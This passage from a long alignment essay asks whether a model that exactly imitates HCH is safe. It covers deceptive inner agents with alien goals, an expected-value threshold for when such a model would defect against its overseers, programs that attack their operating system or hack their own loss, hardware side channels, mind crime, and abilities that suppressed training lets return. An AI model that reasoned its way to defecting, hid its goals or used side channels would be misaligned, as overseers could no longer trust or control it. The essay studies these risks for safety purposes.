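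Hubinger didn't expect anyone to build a massive table, but he had a practical worry that training might do all the optimizing and produce a model that does none itself, yet behaves harmfully because of how training selected its behavior. This could realistically happen through distillation, if a powerful amplified system distills another system and fills the result with unsafe responses. Researchers might then understand the finished model completely and still be unable to guarantee that it is safe, because they didn't understand the process that produced it.

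Christiano replied that the training process that produced the table is "what we should be interested in." His version of the standard is that overseers should know everything useful that a given computation knows. They easily do for the table, which only looks things up, but they may not for the training process. A reader of Shah's post had similarly suggested that, in noughts and crosses, goal-directed behavior goes into creating the table, or even into specifying it. Shah agreed that some goal distinguishes those moves from all the other possible ones, but added that the goal need not be long-term or inside the AI system.

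But if people somehow knew that every entry in the table matched HCH's answer, they would be equally safe whether Hugh's copies had filled it in or a deceiver had done so for its own reasons. Nobody will know this about a real model, so Christiano's advice is still good.

### An imitator with goals of its own

The hardest case for the argument is a capable model with alien goals that imitates HCH because it has worked out that this best serves those goals on every possible input. This is much stranger than the deceptive alignment in Section 1. An ordinary deceiver would answer differently from HCH if it saw an opportunity, so it isn't an exact imitator. A model that counts its answers and deviates only on the thousandth isn't one either, because it gives the wrong joint probabilities for the answers to some list of a thousand questions.

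A small calculation shows how odd an exact imitator of this kind would have to be. Suppose it gains $G$ if it acts on its own goal when nobody can stop it, and loses $L$ if it tries when somebody can. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to nobody being able to stop it. Acting is worthwhile when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If $G$ is 99 times as large as $L$, the model should act as soon as $p$ exceeds 1%. To be an exact copy, it must stay below that threshold whatever anyone types, even if it is shown a forged news report that its overseers have gone, or a true one with a hundred pages of server logs attached. So a model that can predict HCH perfectly would have to either be almost unaffected by evidence about its own situation or have a goal so narrow that such evidence is irrelevant, such as collecting one point for every answer that matches HCH's.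 That goal is alien, but it's hard to see how it would make the answers dangerous.

A comparison from Cohen and Hutter helps to show how little an alien goal could do here. They imagine a network in which one part calculates what a human would do and an inner agent decides whether to let that calculation through. During training, the agent's only important jobs are to direct the first part to imitate and to approve the result. They recall an episode of the television drama *The Crown* in which the new queen complains that her job isn't hard because she never has to make a decision, and her mother answers that it is very hard to have such power and never act on it. Cohen and Hutter agree with the queen that the job is easy, since a rock could do it just as well.

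If a model copies HCH exactly, it follows logically that an alien goal inside it has no effect on its answers that HCH's own motives wouldn't have had. If an inner agent with that goal only decides whether to imitate HCH, replacing it with a component that always approves would leave the probability of every answer unchanged. If the goal instead drives the whole calculation, such a component couldn't replace the model, but the decision to imitate would still be the same on every input.

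Cohen and Hutter also claim that training would get rid of the agent. Its weights would be more useful for something else, such as spotting exceptions, so training should gradually repurpose them. The agent can't do much to prevent this, because its only real choice is whether to approve the imitation, which gives it almost no control over how each update changes its weights. Sharing weights with the imitating part wouldn't protect it either. Cohen and Hutter compare the model to a network that learns to name the subject of an image or the artist of an audio file. If the training on audio stops, the network gets worse at naming artists as the shared weights specialize in images. They say that this is "not a knockdown argument" and that it depends on the model's architecture.

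It is also weakest when the copy is perfect. No change to such a model's weights can lower its loss, and a repurposed agent has no exceptions left to spot. Training might still remove the agent if it favors simpler models, as Cohen and Hutter expect of any common method. Otherwise the agent could survive, and an exact copy of HCH might contain a mind with alien goals, though that mind would have no task to perform.

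### Does behavior settle what a system wants?

Perhaps a goal that never affects behavior isn't a goal. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that goal-directedness is a property of behavior, so two systems that would behave the same way in every situation are equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table. On this view, the table copy of HCH has whatever goals HCH has, so it no longer shows that motives can differ when answers don't.

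Shimi argued that people want to know whether a system has goals so that they can predict other things about it, such as whether it is safe. In Shimi's view, those things depend only on behavior, so goal-directedness should too. Commenters disputed this last step. One objected that two people can be equally angry but not equally dangerous, because one is tired and goes to bed, so anger helps to predict violence without being defined by it. Shimi conceded that the argument probably failed. Another commenter pointed out that goals cause behavior, not the other way round, so even if behavior determines safety, it may not determine goals.

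Another complaint was that the example shouldn't shape everyday concepts, because nobody will ever meet two generally intelligent systems with identical behavior and different goals. Similarly, a rocket engineer doesn't need a concept of length that still works for parts moving at the speed of light. The Go program AlphaGo makes a better example. The full program searches through many possible games before it moves. One of its networks can play very well without any search. An observer would struggle to tell the two apart from their moves, but knowing which is which helps to predict what they will do in positions nobody has seen them play.

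These objections are good, but they do not refute premise 3. They apply to the step from "safety depends on behavior" to "goals depend on behavior", and the argument that the copy is safe needs only the first claim. Someone can believe that the idle agent really has alien goals and still agree that those goals pose no danger to people who use its answers.

Shimi later described the earlier position as confused and restated it in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, which credits Richard Ngo's comments. *Redux* argues that people care about goal-directedness because of the behaviors that come with it, and that studying a system's structure is probably the only practical way to predict what it will do. A reader asked about deception, since a system with a goal could fake any behavior for a while. Shimi's first reaction was that the system must eventually act on its goal to accomplish anything,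 but the idle agent in an exact copy never acts on its goal.

Disagreement about such cases persists because the two usual signs of a goal don't occur together in them. Ordinarily a creature with a goal has an internal state that represents the goal, and behaves in ways the goal explains. The lookup table has only the behavior, and the idle agent has only the internal state. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither sign gives an objective measure. In a maze without cheese, for instance, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other, so a mouse's behavior there can't show whether it wants cheese. To look for the goal inside the mouse, we must first decide which internal states count as goals. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) is more optimistic, and proposes intervening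 on a system to test whether it really stores a goal or only appears to have one. Either view is compatible with premise 3.

### Is alignment only a matter of answers?

Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) takes up nearly the same question. One character, Doomimir, expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and compares a language model to an actress playing a drunk. He argues that predicting what nice people do doesn't make a model nice, just as predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make anyone drunk. The other character, Simplicia, replies that people only need the model to compute nice behavior, and that it doesn't matter whether the actress is really drunk "as long as she stays in character".

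Simplicia's evidence comes from small networks trained to do clock arithmetic, in which 8 plus 10 is 6. One kind of network places the numbers around a circle and uses trigonometry. Another, with a slightly different design, takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and gets the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls. A clock of size $p$ has only $p^2$ pairs of numbers to add, so anyone could check them all. Two networks that got every sum right would be exactly equivalent, and a person who wanted to add hours would have no reason to prefer either method.

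Doomimir answers that goodness is much messier than arithmetic, so training won't pin it down, and that good behavior under observation proves little. A con man who repays a $5 loan may be doing so in order to borrow a larger sum. Simplicia accepts that this kind of deception could become a real problem, but insists that a mismatch has to show up in behavior under some conditions. An exact copy of HCH would repay the large loan whenever HCH would, so they disagree about premise 2, whether the match will hold when the stakes rise.

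Participants in a 2024 discussion on the web forum LessWrong disagreed about whether alignment depends only on an AI's inputs and outputs. The person who started it asked whether it is also wrong for an AI to have a "naughty thought" that another part of it then cancels. Someone replied that an AI may need to generate horrible lines of thought to reject them. The same is surely true of HCH. Hugh can't advise a bank about fraud without thinking through how he would commit it, so a rule against bad thoughts would also rule out HCH, the system the model is supposed to copy.

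Another participant argued that outputs must be what matters because nobody can reliably read an AI's thoughts. The view may well be right, but this is a poor reason for it, because thoughts could matter in themselves even if nobody could read them. Even a partial reading could also warn people about answers they haven't seen yet.

The commenter who defended horrible thoughts allowed an exception. If an AI suffered terribly as it computed its answers, or ran simulations of people being tortured, that would be a harm even if the answers gave no sign of it. The commenter worried that most humans wouldn't care, as long as they didn't have to watch and liked the output. One exact imitator of HCH might suffer over every question, while another could be a lookup table, with nothing in it that could suffer. They would be equally safe for the people who use their answers, but there would be a moral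 objection to running the one that suffers.

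## Can a model with all the right answers do harm in other ways?

A model that answers exactly as HCH does could still involve suffering inside the machine, or damage the outside world through other things it does before answering. A commenter called Ofer raised both harms as objections to Hubinger's 2020 definition of "outer aligned at optimum".

Let M be any program that gets the best possible score, and let M⁺ be a program that first attacks its computer's operating system and then runs M. The two return the same answer to every question, so a loss function that looks only at answers gives

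$$L(M^+) = L(M) = \ell^*.$$

Hubinger's definition requires every top-scoring model to be aligned, but M⁺ isn't trying to do what we want. The argument doesn't depend on HCH, so Ofer concluded that no loss function meets the definition unless no model reaches its best score. In a second version, M⁺ begins with a "mind crime", a computation that itself wrongs someone, such as simulating a person in agony.

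Ofer later conceded that his argument might not apply to a loss function that measured more than the output. A penalty on a program's length, for instance, would give M⁺ a worse score than M, because M⁺ contains M plus the attack. But a length penalty doesn't measure harm. The shortest program that gives HCH's answers might simulate a billion people in full, because it can reuse one description of Hugh for all of them, while shortcuts that reduce the computation would make the program longer.

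Taken literally, Hubinger's definition doesn't distinguish M from M⁺, because it treats them as the same function from questions to answers. Another reader asked whether the loss was supposed to depend only on inputs and outputs. Hubinger replied, in the thread *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?*, that he would include "all possible input/output channels" in the function. An attack on the operating system then counts as an output, as text on a screen does, so M⁺ is a different function from M. He would also call it an outer alignment failure if a model exploited a security hole to change its own score, because the ways to hack a loss function are part of its specification.

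### What the reply costs

On this wider view, a program turns a question $q$ into a pair $(a, e)$, where $a$ is the answer and $e$ is everything else that running the program does, including heat, timing, changes to memory and radio emissions. To score $e$ by imitation, the builders need to know the correct $e$. HCH supplies the correct $a$, but it is an imaginary set of people, so it has no memory chips or processor timings to copy.

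Nobody wants a question-answering machine to copy HCH's physical effects literally, since it would then have to give off as much heat as all the people in HCH. A resting person gives off roughly 100 watts, so the finite tree of 1.1 billion people would give off about 111 gigawatts.

The builders therefore need a separate requirement that $e$, the machine's effects beyond its answers, stay within some range that hurts nobody, whatever the questions are. They can't require that it have no other effects, because every computer takes time and gives off heat. This brings back Yudkowsky's "X-and-only-X" problem, almost in its original form. Exact imitation keeps hidden transmitters out of the programs that M writes, but M itself could still act as a hidden transmitter.

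Engineers can do a lot about this without knowing anything about HCH. They can run M on an isolated, shielded machine and release its answers at fixed times. But nobody has a complete list of what $e$ includes. The thesis *Transient-Execution Attacks* describes a gap between a processor's defined interface and the physical chip. The chip sometimes performs operations that it shouldn't and then discards the results. These operations have no effect at the interface, but they leave traces that attackers can exploit. Processors had worked like this for decades before the research field began in 2018.

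Researchers keep finding new channels. Processors and graphics chips carry out some memory operations out of order to save time, and do so more often when other parts of the chip are busy. In *Memory DisOrder*, Siddens, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use this reordering to infer what else a machine is doing. Their method needs no timer, so taking accurate clocks away from untrusted programs wouldn't stop it.

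These channels leak information to someone who is already listening, which is far less serious than seizing a data center. But they show that a chip can return the right result every time and still have effects its designers didn't intend.

### Does this refute the argument?

It refutes the third premise as Section 2 stated it, that safety depends only on a system's answers and their use. People could use M and M⁺ for the same purpose and get the same answers, and one of them would be attacking their computers. A better version is

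$$\mathrm{Safe}(X,u) = f(A(X), E(X), u),$$

where $E(X)$ stands for all the other effects of running $X$. The argument then needs another premise, that running M has no harmful effects apart from its answers. With both changes, M is as safe for the people around it as HCH's advice would be. But it's no longer true that all the remaining risk lies in imperfect imitation, since M could match HCH perfectly and fail the new premise.

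Ofer's case seems to call for amending the argument rather than abandoning it. The reasoning about answers still holds, because the advice from M⁺ is exactly as good as HCH's. The old premise that M matches HCH also rules out some attacks, depending on what counts as an answer. If an answer is whatever the program hands to the operating system, M could match HCH while a hacked operating system shows the government something else. If an answer is whatever appears on the government's screen, such tampering makes M differ from HCH, so the premise already excludes it. Even then, the premise doesn't exclude attacks on other targets, such as a bank account.

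### Would a trained model look for side channels?

Ofer showed that a harmful twin exists, but training might not find it. Cohen and Hutter give a reason to think it wouldn't, in response to an argument they attribute to Yudkowsky. Predicting well requires deciding what to think about. According to the argument, an inner process that makes those decisions has accurate prediction as its goal, and it could predict more accurately if it first took control of humanity and all available resources.

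Cohen and Hutter reply that the process can't pursue a goal without beliefs about what its own choices do, and they compare two sets of such beliefs. In the narrow set, its choices affect only the computation, and nothing matters after the prediction comes out. In the wide set, its choices also affect Earth through the physical computer. Both sets include detailed knowledge of Earth, because the process has to predict people who live there. The wide set also needs a rule for how each choice the process considers would change Earth, including choices it never makes. Cohen and Hutter argue that knowledge of physics doesn't supply this rule, so the wide set is more complicated.

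The narrow beliefs also fit everything the process has experienced, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effect until it finishes. A process that prefers simple explanations should adopt them. It would then have no reason to look for a side channel, so it would be unlikely ever to start using one.

They also say that M probably needs some part that can plan in order to imitate people who make plans. If asked how to get computers manufactured using email and a bank account, that part may work out which emails to send. But its plan is only a set of values in memory, which M uses to predict what a person would do, and nothing in M sends the emails.

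The weak step is from "it has never had such an effect" to "it won't believe that it could". Someone who has never pulled a fire alarm still knows what would happen. An exact copy of HCH has to answer questions about processor attacks as well as a billion copies of Hugh could, so the relevant knowledge must be available somewhere in it. But the inner process might lack the belief that it is itself a program on such a processor. Cohen and Hutter argue elsewhere in the paper, though, that a planner does not need any belief about which part of the world it is.

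However, iterated amplification gives M some use for that belief. H's answers in training depend on the current model's answers to the subquestions, so M can predict H better if it can work out how a model like itself would have answered. This gives M a reason to represent its own outputs as events in the world, which the narrow beliefs leave out, although the reason applies only to the effects of its answers and not to its radio emissions.

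Cohen and Hutter also assume that the process aims for accuracy in its current prediction. A process with a longer-term goal would have more reason to work out how its choices affect Earth. Their argument makes it plausible that a trained imitator will satisfy this assumption, but the builders still need it to hold, and they should still shield the machine.

### Harm inside the machine

Hubinger's reply doesn't address the second version of M⁺, which simulates a person in agony before it answers. The extra work would probably change the machine's heat and timing, but those changes aren't why the simulation is wrong.

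The term "mind crime" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* give the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology, then quickly destroys the simulations. Bostrom lists mind crime among "malignant" failures, which involve human extinction. A member of the group objected that mind crime doesn't stop actual humans from doing anything. That seems right, and it may be why arguments about whether an AI is safe for its users easily leave mind crime out.

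The worry applies to HCH more than to most tasks, because M has to work out what people would think, and one way to do that is to simulate them thinking. HCH itself wrongs nobody, since it doesn't exist, but a model that simulated the tree in enough detail might bring Hugh's copies into existence, each to work for a day and then stop. For the finite tree, that would be about three million years of experience per question. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that the same computation produces the same amount of experience at any speed, and that running it twice produces twice as much. On their view, faster hardware wouldn't reduce the total, but if two ministers asked the same question, reusing the first answer would avoid another three million years of experience.

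Whether this would be morally wrong depends partly on what Hugh's day is like. He might enjoy it, or he might have a migraine and spend the day reading descriptions of torture to answer a question about war crimes.

A trained model may take shortcuts instead of simulating anyone. But Cole Wyeth wants an imitator to be a strict simulation because that would keep it matching what it imitates. So the design that gives the best reason to trust the match may also be the most likely to contain someone who can suffer.

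The answers wouldn't reveal which kind of model it was, just as an audience would see the same performance whether or not a digital actor had suffering models inside it. Bostrom and Shulman see nothing wrong with a contented digital actor playing a character in pain. They make an exception for "method acting" that creates models of the character inside the actor, if those models suffer while the actor feels fine.

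### What would make a simulated person count?

In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) propose a way to identify candidate moral patients, beings whose interests may count for their own sake, without first settling on a theory of consciousness. They argue that we should treat a system as a candidate if it has a sufficiently developed functional self. They define a functional self by four components that together guide what a system does: it treats certain thoughts and actions as its own, remembers its past, has beliefs about itself, and judges things by its goals.

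A detailed simulation of Hugh would probably qualify. He would remember his childhood and feel bound by his promises. The childhood never happened to this copy, but Yoshizawa and Kanai count even a fictional history as part of a self if the system holds it as its own past. Each running copy would be a separate candidate.

They acknowledge a serious rival view, that only beings that can feel good or bad have interests. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) lists several theories on which an AI could be a moral patient without being conscious, and concludes that it is hard to rule all of them out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a system could also be conscious without being a moral patient, for instance if none of its experiences felt good or bad.

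The lookup-table copy of HCH may print "my back hurts", but it has no self that uses the sentence to decide anything, so running it raises no question about anyone's interests. If the builders got the entries by simulating people, filling the table might raise a major question about those people's interests, but looking up an answer afterward doesn't create anyone new.

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, uses such tables to argue that current language models aren't conscious. Scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing what it predicts from a system's workings with what they infer from the system's reports and behavior. Suppose a scientist replaces the system with a table that gives the same answers. If the theory's prediction changes, it conflicts with the unchanged reports, and Hoel counts the theory as false. If the prediction can never change,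 the theory only restates the behavior, and no test could refute it. Hoel thinks language models are close enough to tables for this to rule out every testable theory on which they are conscious. The argument doesn't apply to systems that keep learning as they run. If Hoel is right, a copy of HCH built like today's models, with fixed weights, would contain no conscious being that could be wronged.

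The table's reports aren't good evidence that it feels pain, since "my back hurts" is in the table because Hugh would have said it. The reports therefore don't refute a theory that denies the table any pain, and such a theory seems to be right about the table.

If inspectors could record every physical effect a machine had on the outside world, they could judge whether it had harmed anyone there without knowing how it worked. Its internals would matter as the cause of those effects and as a guide to what it might do next. But the record wouldn't settle whether the machine had wronged someone inside it, because that depends on the internals. Bostrom and Shulman accept that regulators may need to restrict harms "entirely within the private thought of AIs". To protect privacy, they suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind with full access to the hardware that reports any crime and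 then discards its memory of the inspection.

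## Does the equivalence last if the model is trained further?

So far, M's weights have stayed fixed while people compared its answers with HCH's. But developers usually train a model further, to correct a fault or prepare the next version. Training changes the weights, and two models that give the same answers can have quite different weights.

Two tiny models can show the problem. One multiplies its input $x$ by a single weight, $w = 2$. The other multiplies $x$ by two weights, $a = 4$ and $b = 0.5$. Since $ab = 2$, the models give the same output for every input.

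Now train both for one step at $x = 1$ towards a target of 3, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how strongly the loss depends on it. Both models answer 2, so both are too low by 1. The answer of the single-weight model rises one for one with $w$, so

$$w = 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.1.$$

In the two-weight model, the answer depends on $a$ at the rate $b$, and on $b$ at the rate $a$:

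$$a = 4 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 4.05, \qquad b = 0.5 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.9, \qquad ab = 3.645.$$

Before this step, both models would have answered 20 to an input of 10. Now they answer 21 and 36.45.

The same thing happens in larger models. If $\nabla f(x)$ lists how strongly the answer to $x$ depends on each weight, a small training step at $x$ towards a target $t$ changes the answer to any other question $y$ by about

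$$\Delta f(y) \approx \eta\,\big(t - f(x)\big)\,\nabla f(y)\cdot\nabla f(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Equivalent models have the same error $t - f(x)$, but the last factor depends on their weights. With $x = y = 1$, it is 1 for the single-weight model and $4^2 + 0.5^2 = 16.25$ for the other.

With more training on this one example, both models would settle on a slope of 3 and agree again, but only because the problem has just one right slope. Suppose instead that two models both answer 2 to each of two questions. The first is a lookup table with a separate weight for each question. The second multiplies a shared weight of 1 by a separate weight of 2 for each question. If we train both on the first question until they answer 3, the table still answers 2 to the second question, while the model with the shared weight answers about 2.7.

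Correcting one answer changes a single entry in a lookup table, but correcting a general rule changes many answers. Developers may want either result. A correction to the dose of one medicine should leave most other doses alone, but a correction to how a model converts pounds to kilograms should change them all.

### Real models with the same answers

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, did the equivalent of this with trained language models. Attention heads in these models determine which parts of a text the model draws on. For each head, this depends on the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying one matrix by a number and dividing the other by the same number doesn't change the output. Kim rescaled heads this way, confirmed that the predictions were the same, and calculated what the next training step would do.

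In 66 tests on text classifiers, rescaling made the immediate change in the product 10 to 23 times as large (median about 17), but no classifier changed any of its labels. Among all the models Kim tested, the largest disagreement was in GPT-2-large, where rounding errors changed about 0.05% of next-word predictions in one test. This is about as close to exact equivalence as computer arithmetic allows.

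Kim chose the scales, and ordinary models are much less lopsided. In eight public models, balancing the paired matrices required scaling by factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. But engineers do rescale weights when they compress a model, and they may reasonably believe this changes nothing. Kim also found the dependence in the updates of AdamW, a widely used training method more elaborate than plain gradient descent.

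### An ability that comes back

More worryingly for safety, a model could keep a dangerous ability that never shows in its answers and recover it after a little training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this with harmless abilities.

They trained one small language model on a billion tokens (word fragments) of English and another on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The English-only model represented the ideal result of removing Korean from the bilingual model. They then trained two student models to match the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model, and the other started with random weights. For both students, the average difference from those probabilities fell towards zero.

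Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates and looked at the fastest recovery. The student that had once been bilingual learned Korean much faster than the others. The student that started from random weights learned it at nearly the same rate as the model that had never been trained on it. A second experiment, which aimed to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division, gave the same pattern.

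The match was very close, but only on average and only on text like the training text, so the bilingual student might still have differed from the target on some unusual input. But the student with random weights had also matched the target only on average, so an imperfect match doesn't readily explain why the bilingual student relearned Korean so much faster. The natural explanation is that training suppressed Korean in the bilingual model without erasing the weights that made it possible.

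If the removed ability were writing cyberweapons, both students might look equally safe to a user who could only ask them questions, but they wouldn't be equally safe to give to someone who could train them. The idle agent from Section 3, a part with alien goals that always lets an exact copy imitate HCH, may pose a similar risk, because a training step could change when it lets the copy answer. Lee and colleagues didn't test for anything like this, and training might just as well remove the agent.

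### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color, so the picture shows the network's answer for every pixel in the frame. This allows a much more complete comparison of answers than anyone could make between language models.

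The original network drew a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues rearranged that network into standard layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the skull, and the two pictures looked identical.

The bred network represented the skull's symmetry early and used the same features for both sides. The trained network built the sides from a disorganized patchwork of features and produced the symmetry only in its last layer. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation" because it splits one idea into several disconnected pieces and mixes them with pieces of unrelated ideas.

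Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. Varying some weights in the bred network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied only distorted the picture. They expect fractured networks to be worse at learning new things, since learning moves a network through nearby settings of its weights. That seems plausible, but these comparisons changed weights by hand and didn't train either network on a new picture. The networks were also matched only on the pixels in the frame, although both would accept coordinates outside it.

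Lee and colleagues found that the student with random weights was the one that behaved like the original under further training, but in this experiment the network that started from random weights was the one that behaved unlike the original when its weights changed. Starting from random weights removes whatever the old weights stored, but it doesn't make the new model work the same way as its target.

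### Traits that pass through unrelated answers

Further training can also change answers on subjects that the training data never mentions. *Subliminal Learning* (Alex Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reported this, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When the student has the same starting weights as the teacher, it often comes to name the same animal as its favorite. In one setting, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

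A short calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Let $\delta$ be the small change in weights that would give a model the teacher's love of wolves, and let $J$ record how the student's outputs on a list of numbers depend on each of its weights. If the teacher is the student plus this change, their outputs on the list differ by about $J\delta$. Training the student to close that gap moves its weights by $\eta J^{\top} J\delta$, and the overlap of this movement with $\delta$ is

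$$\delta \cdot \eta J^{\top} J \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So, for small steps, the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it usually moves towards it. If the student is instead an equivalent model with different weights, and so a different table $J'$, its weights move by $\eta J'^{\top} J\delta$, and nothing in the calculation links that movement to wolves. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a similar analysis of an idealized single step, again assuming that teacher and student start from the same weights.

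Experiments with different students mostly fit this account. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen student and a Llama student that learned from the same million lists, written by a Qwen model told to love cats. After training, the Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student that learned from a cat-loving OLMo model named cats in 1.2% of its answers, slightly less often than before training.

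Abilities can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered ordinary, unrelated instructions. A student that started from the teacher's original weights got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it stayed far below the teacher. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

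However, a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small Pythia models that differed only in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. A run passed their test if the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs passed, and the median gain in the animal's probability among those runs was 35 percentage points. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. When the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, using the same model no longer gave a consistent advantage.

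The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues could remove it by changing the instructions before each question, or by training all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, got transfer when they trained all the weights, so the add-on alone doesn't explain the effect.

None of these students were equivalent before training. Qwen and Llama already gave different answers and have different designs, so internals alone can't explain the gap between them. A student that learns to write the teacher's lists matches the teacher only on such lists. Still, the experiments show that the same training data can affect different models very differently, including on questions the data didn't cover.

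### When the function fixes the weights

Some theorems partly support the opposite conclusion. They concern ReLU networks, whose neurons pass on a positive signal and replace a negative one with zero. In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* (2020), Phuong and Lampert constructed, for every architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before, a network whose function almost completely determines its weights. Leaving aside some degenerate cases, any other network of the same architecture that computes the same function can differ from it in only two ways. The neurons within a layer may be reordered, and the weights into a neuron may be multiplied by a positive number if the weights out of it are divided by the same number.

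The proof uses the shape of the function a ReLU network computes, which consists of flat pieces that meet at folds, like a creased sheet of paper. Each neuron can add a fold, and a fold from a later layer bends where it crosses a fold from an earlier one. If the folds cross often enough, someone who knows the whole function can work out which layer each fold came from, and then recover the weights.

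Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved that such networks also exist when every layer is at least as wide as the input, and that choosing weights at random gives one with a probability above zero. Their experiments suggest that this probability falls towards zero as networks get deeper, but rises towards one as the layers and the input get wider together. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended the result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two neurons wide. They also found networks in which no neuron is superfluous, but the weights can still change in ways other than the two symmetries without changing the function.

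Where a theorem of this kind applies, two networks that agree everywhere must have the same internals, except for the order and scale of their neurons, so one couldn't contain an idle schemer that the other lacked. They might still learn differently, because rescaling neurons affects ordinary training, although reordering them doesn't. The model with $a = 4$ and $b = 0.5$ is a rescaled version of one with $a = b = \sqrt{2}$, but the training step that takes its slope to 3.645 takes the balanced version's only to 2.42. Phuong and Lampert note that other researchers have proposed training methods that ignore scale, which would remove this difference.

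The theorems don't apply to HCH, because HCH isn't a network and has no layers or weights for M's to match. At most, a theorem could compare two models of the same architecture that both copied HCH exactly. Even then, agreement on every question wouldn't be enough. The proofs assume that the networks agree throughout a continuous region of inputs, and questions are separate strings of characters. Some results cover finite sets of inputs, but the one by Stock and Gribonval that *Flat oceans* (2026) mentions only determines the weights among nearby settings. Modern language models are also more complicated than the networks in these proofs.

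Another difficulty is that M's further training has no counterpart in HCH. Suppose developers train M on the news that regulators have withdrawn a medicine. The natural new comparison is with an HCH in which Hugh has heard the news. Hugh would stop recommending the medicine, reconsider treatments that rely on it and perhaps trust its manufacturer less. How M's answers to other questions change depends on its weights, so its perfect match with the old HCH gives no reason to expect a match with the new one.

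### What this means for iterated amplification

An exact copy of HCH is partly protected against further rounds of amplification. If H consults M and M already answers exactly as HCH would, H's answers will also match HCH's. M's average error is then as low as it can be, so training doesn't move its parameters in any direction on average. Our two tiny models would also stay the same if the target were 2.

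This protection is weaker than it looks. Real training uses a limited sample of answers, so individual steps still change the weights by amounts that depend on their current values. Many developers, including Lee and colleagues in their language experiment, also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it shrinks each weight by 1%, the single-weight model's slope falls to 1.98 and the two-weight model's to 1.9602, even though neither had made an error.

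The larger problem comes earlier, because a model has to be trained into a copy of HCH in rounds, and the target changes each round. Suppose two models, A and B, both perfectly reproduce the team of 11 people from the second round. H gets the same help from either model in the third round, so H writes the same answers for training. If each model then learns those answers starting from its own weights, A and B may agree on all the training questions but differ on others, as the small table and the model with the shared weight did.

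In the fourth round, H may ask subquestions on which A and B now differ. From then on, H's answers depend on which model H is using, and so do the training targets. Unlimited data and perfect optimization would prevent this, because both models would match the team of 111 people on every question before the fourth round began. Without both, a perfect match in one round doesn't carry over to the next.

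This also limits the premise that safety depends only on a system's answers, its other physical effects and how people use it. If people only ask the model questions, the premise still holds for those who rely on the answers. If they also train it further, safety depends on its weights too, because A and B can have the same answers and effects, get the same treatment and still end up different.

### Freeze, restart or check again?

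The simplest way to preserve the equivalence is to freeze the weights. The argument that an exact copy of HCH is safe then applies for as long as they stay frozen. The frozen model can still use information about recent events if it is included in the question. For example, if someone pastes in a notice that a medicine has been withdrawn, M will respond as HCH would after reading it.

The freeze has to cover compression too. Kim took a text classifier and a rescaled version that gave identical predictions, then removed from each the 22 attention heads that ranked lowest on a common measure of importance. The two sets of removed heads differed in only four heads, but one version then scored 50.92% and the other 94.84%. A freeze also can't stop someone who steals the weights from training them. Developers who use iterated amplification can freeze only the final model, because the method works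 by training the earlier ones.

Developers could instead start each round from random weights. The results from Lee and colleagues are good evidence that this discards abilities the previous model had stopped showing. Because it takes a lot of computing, they also tried a partial restart, which shrinks the old weights, mixes in random noise and then retrains the damaged model to recover its old answers. More damage gave more protection against relearning but took more computing. In their language and arithmetic tests, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computing. On a larger existing model, the method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about five points.

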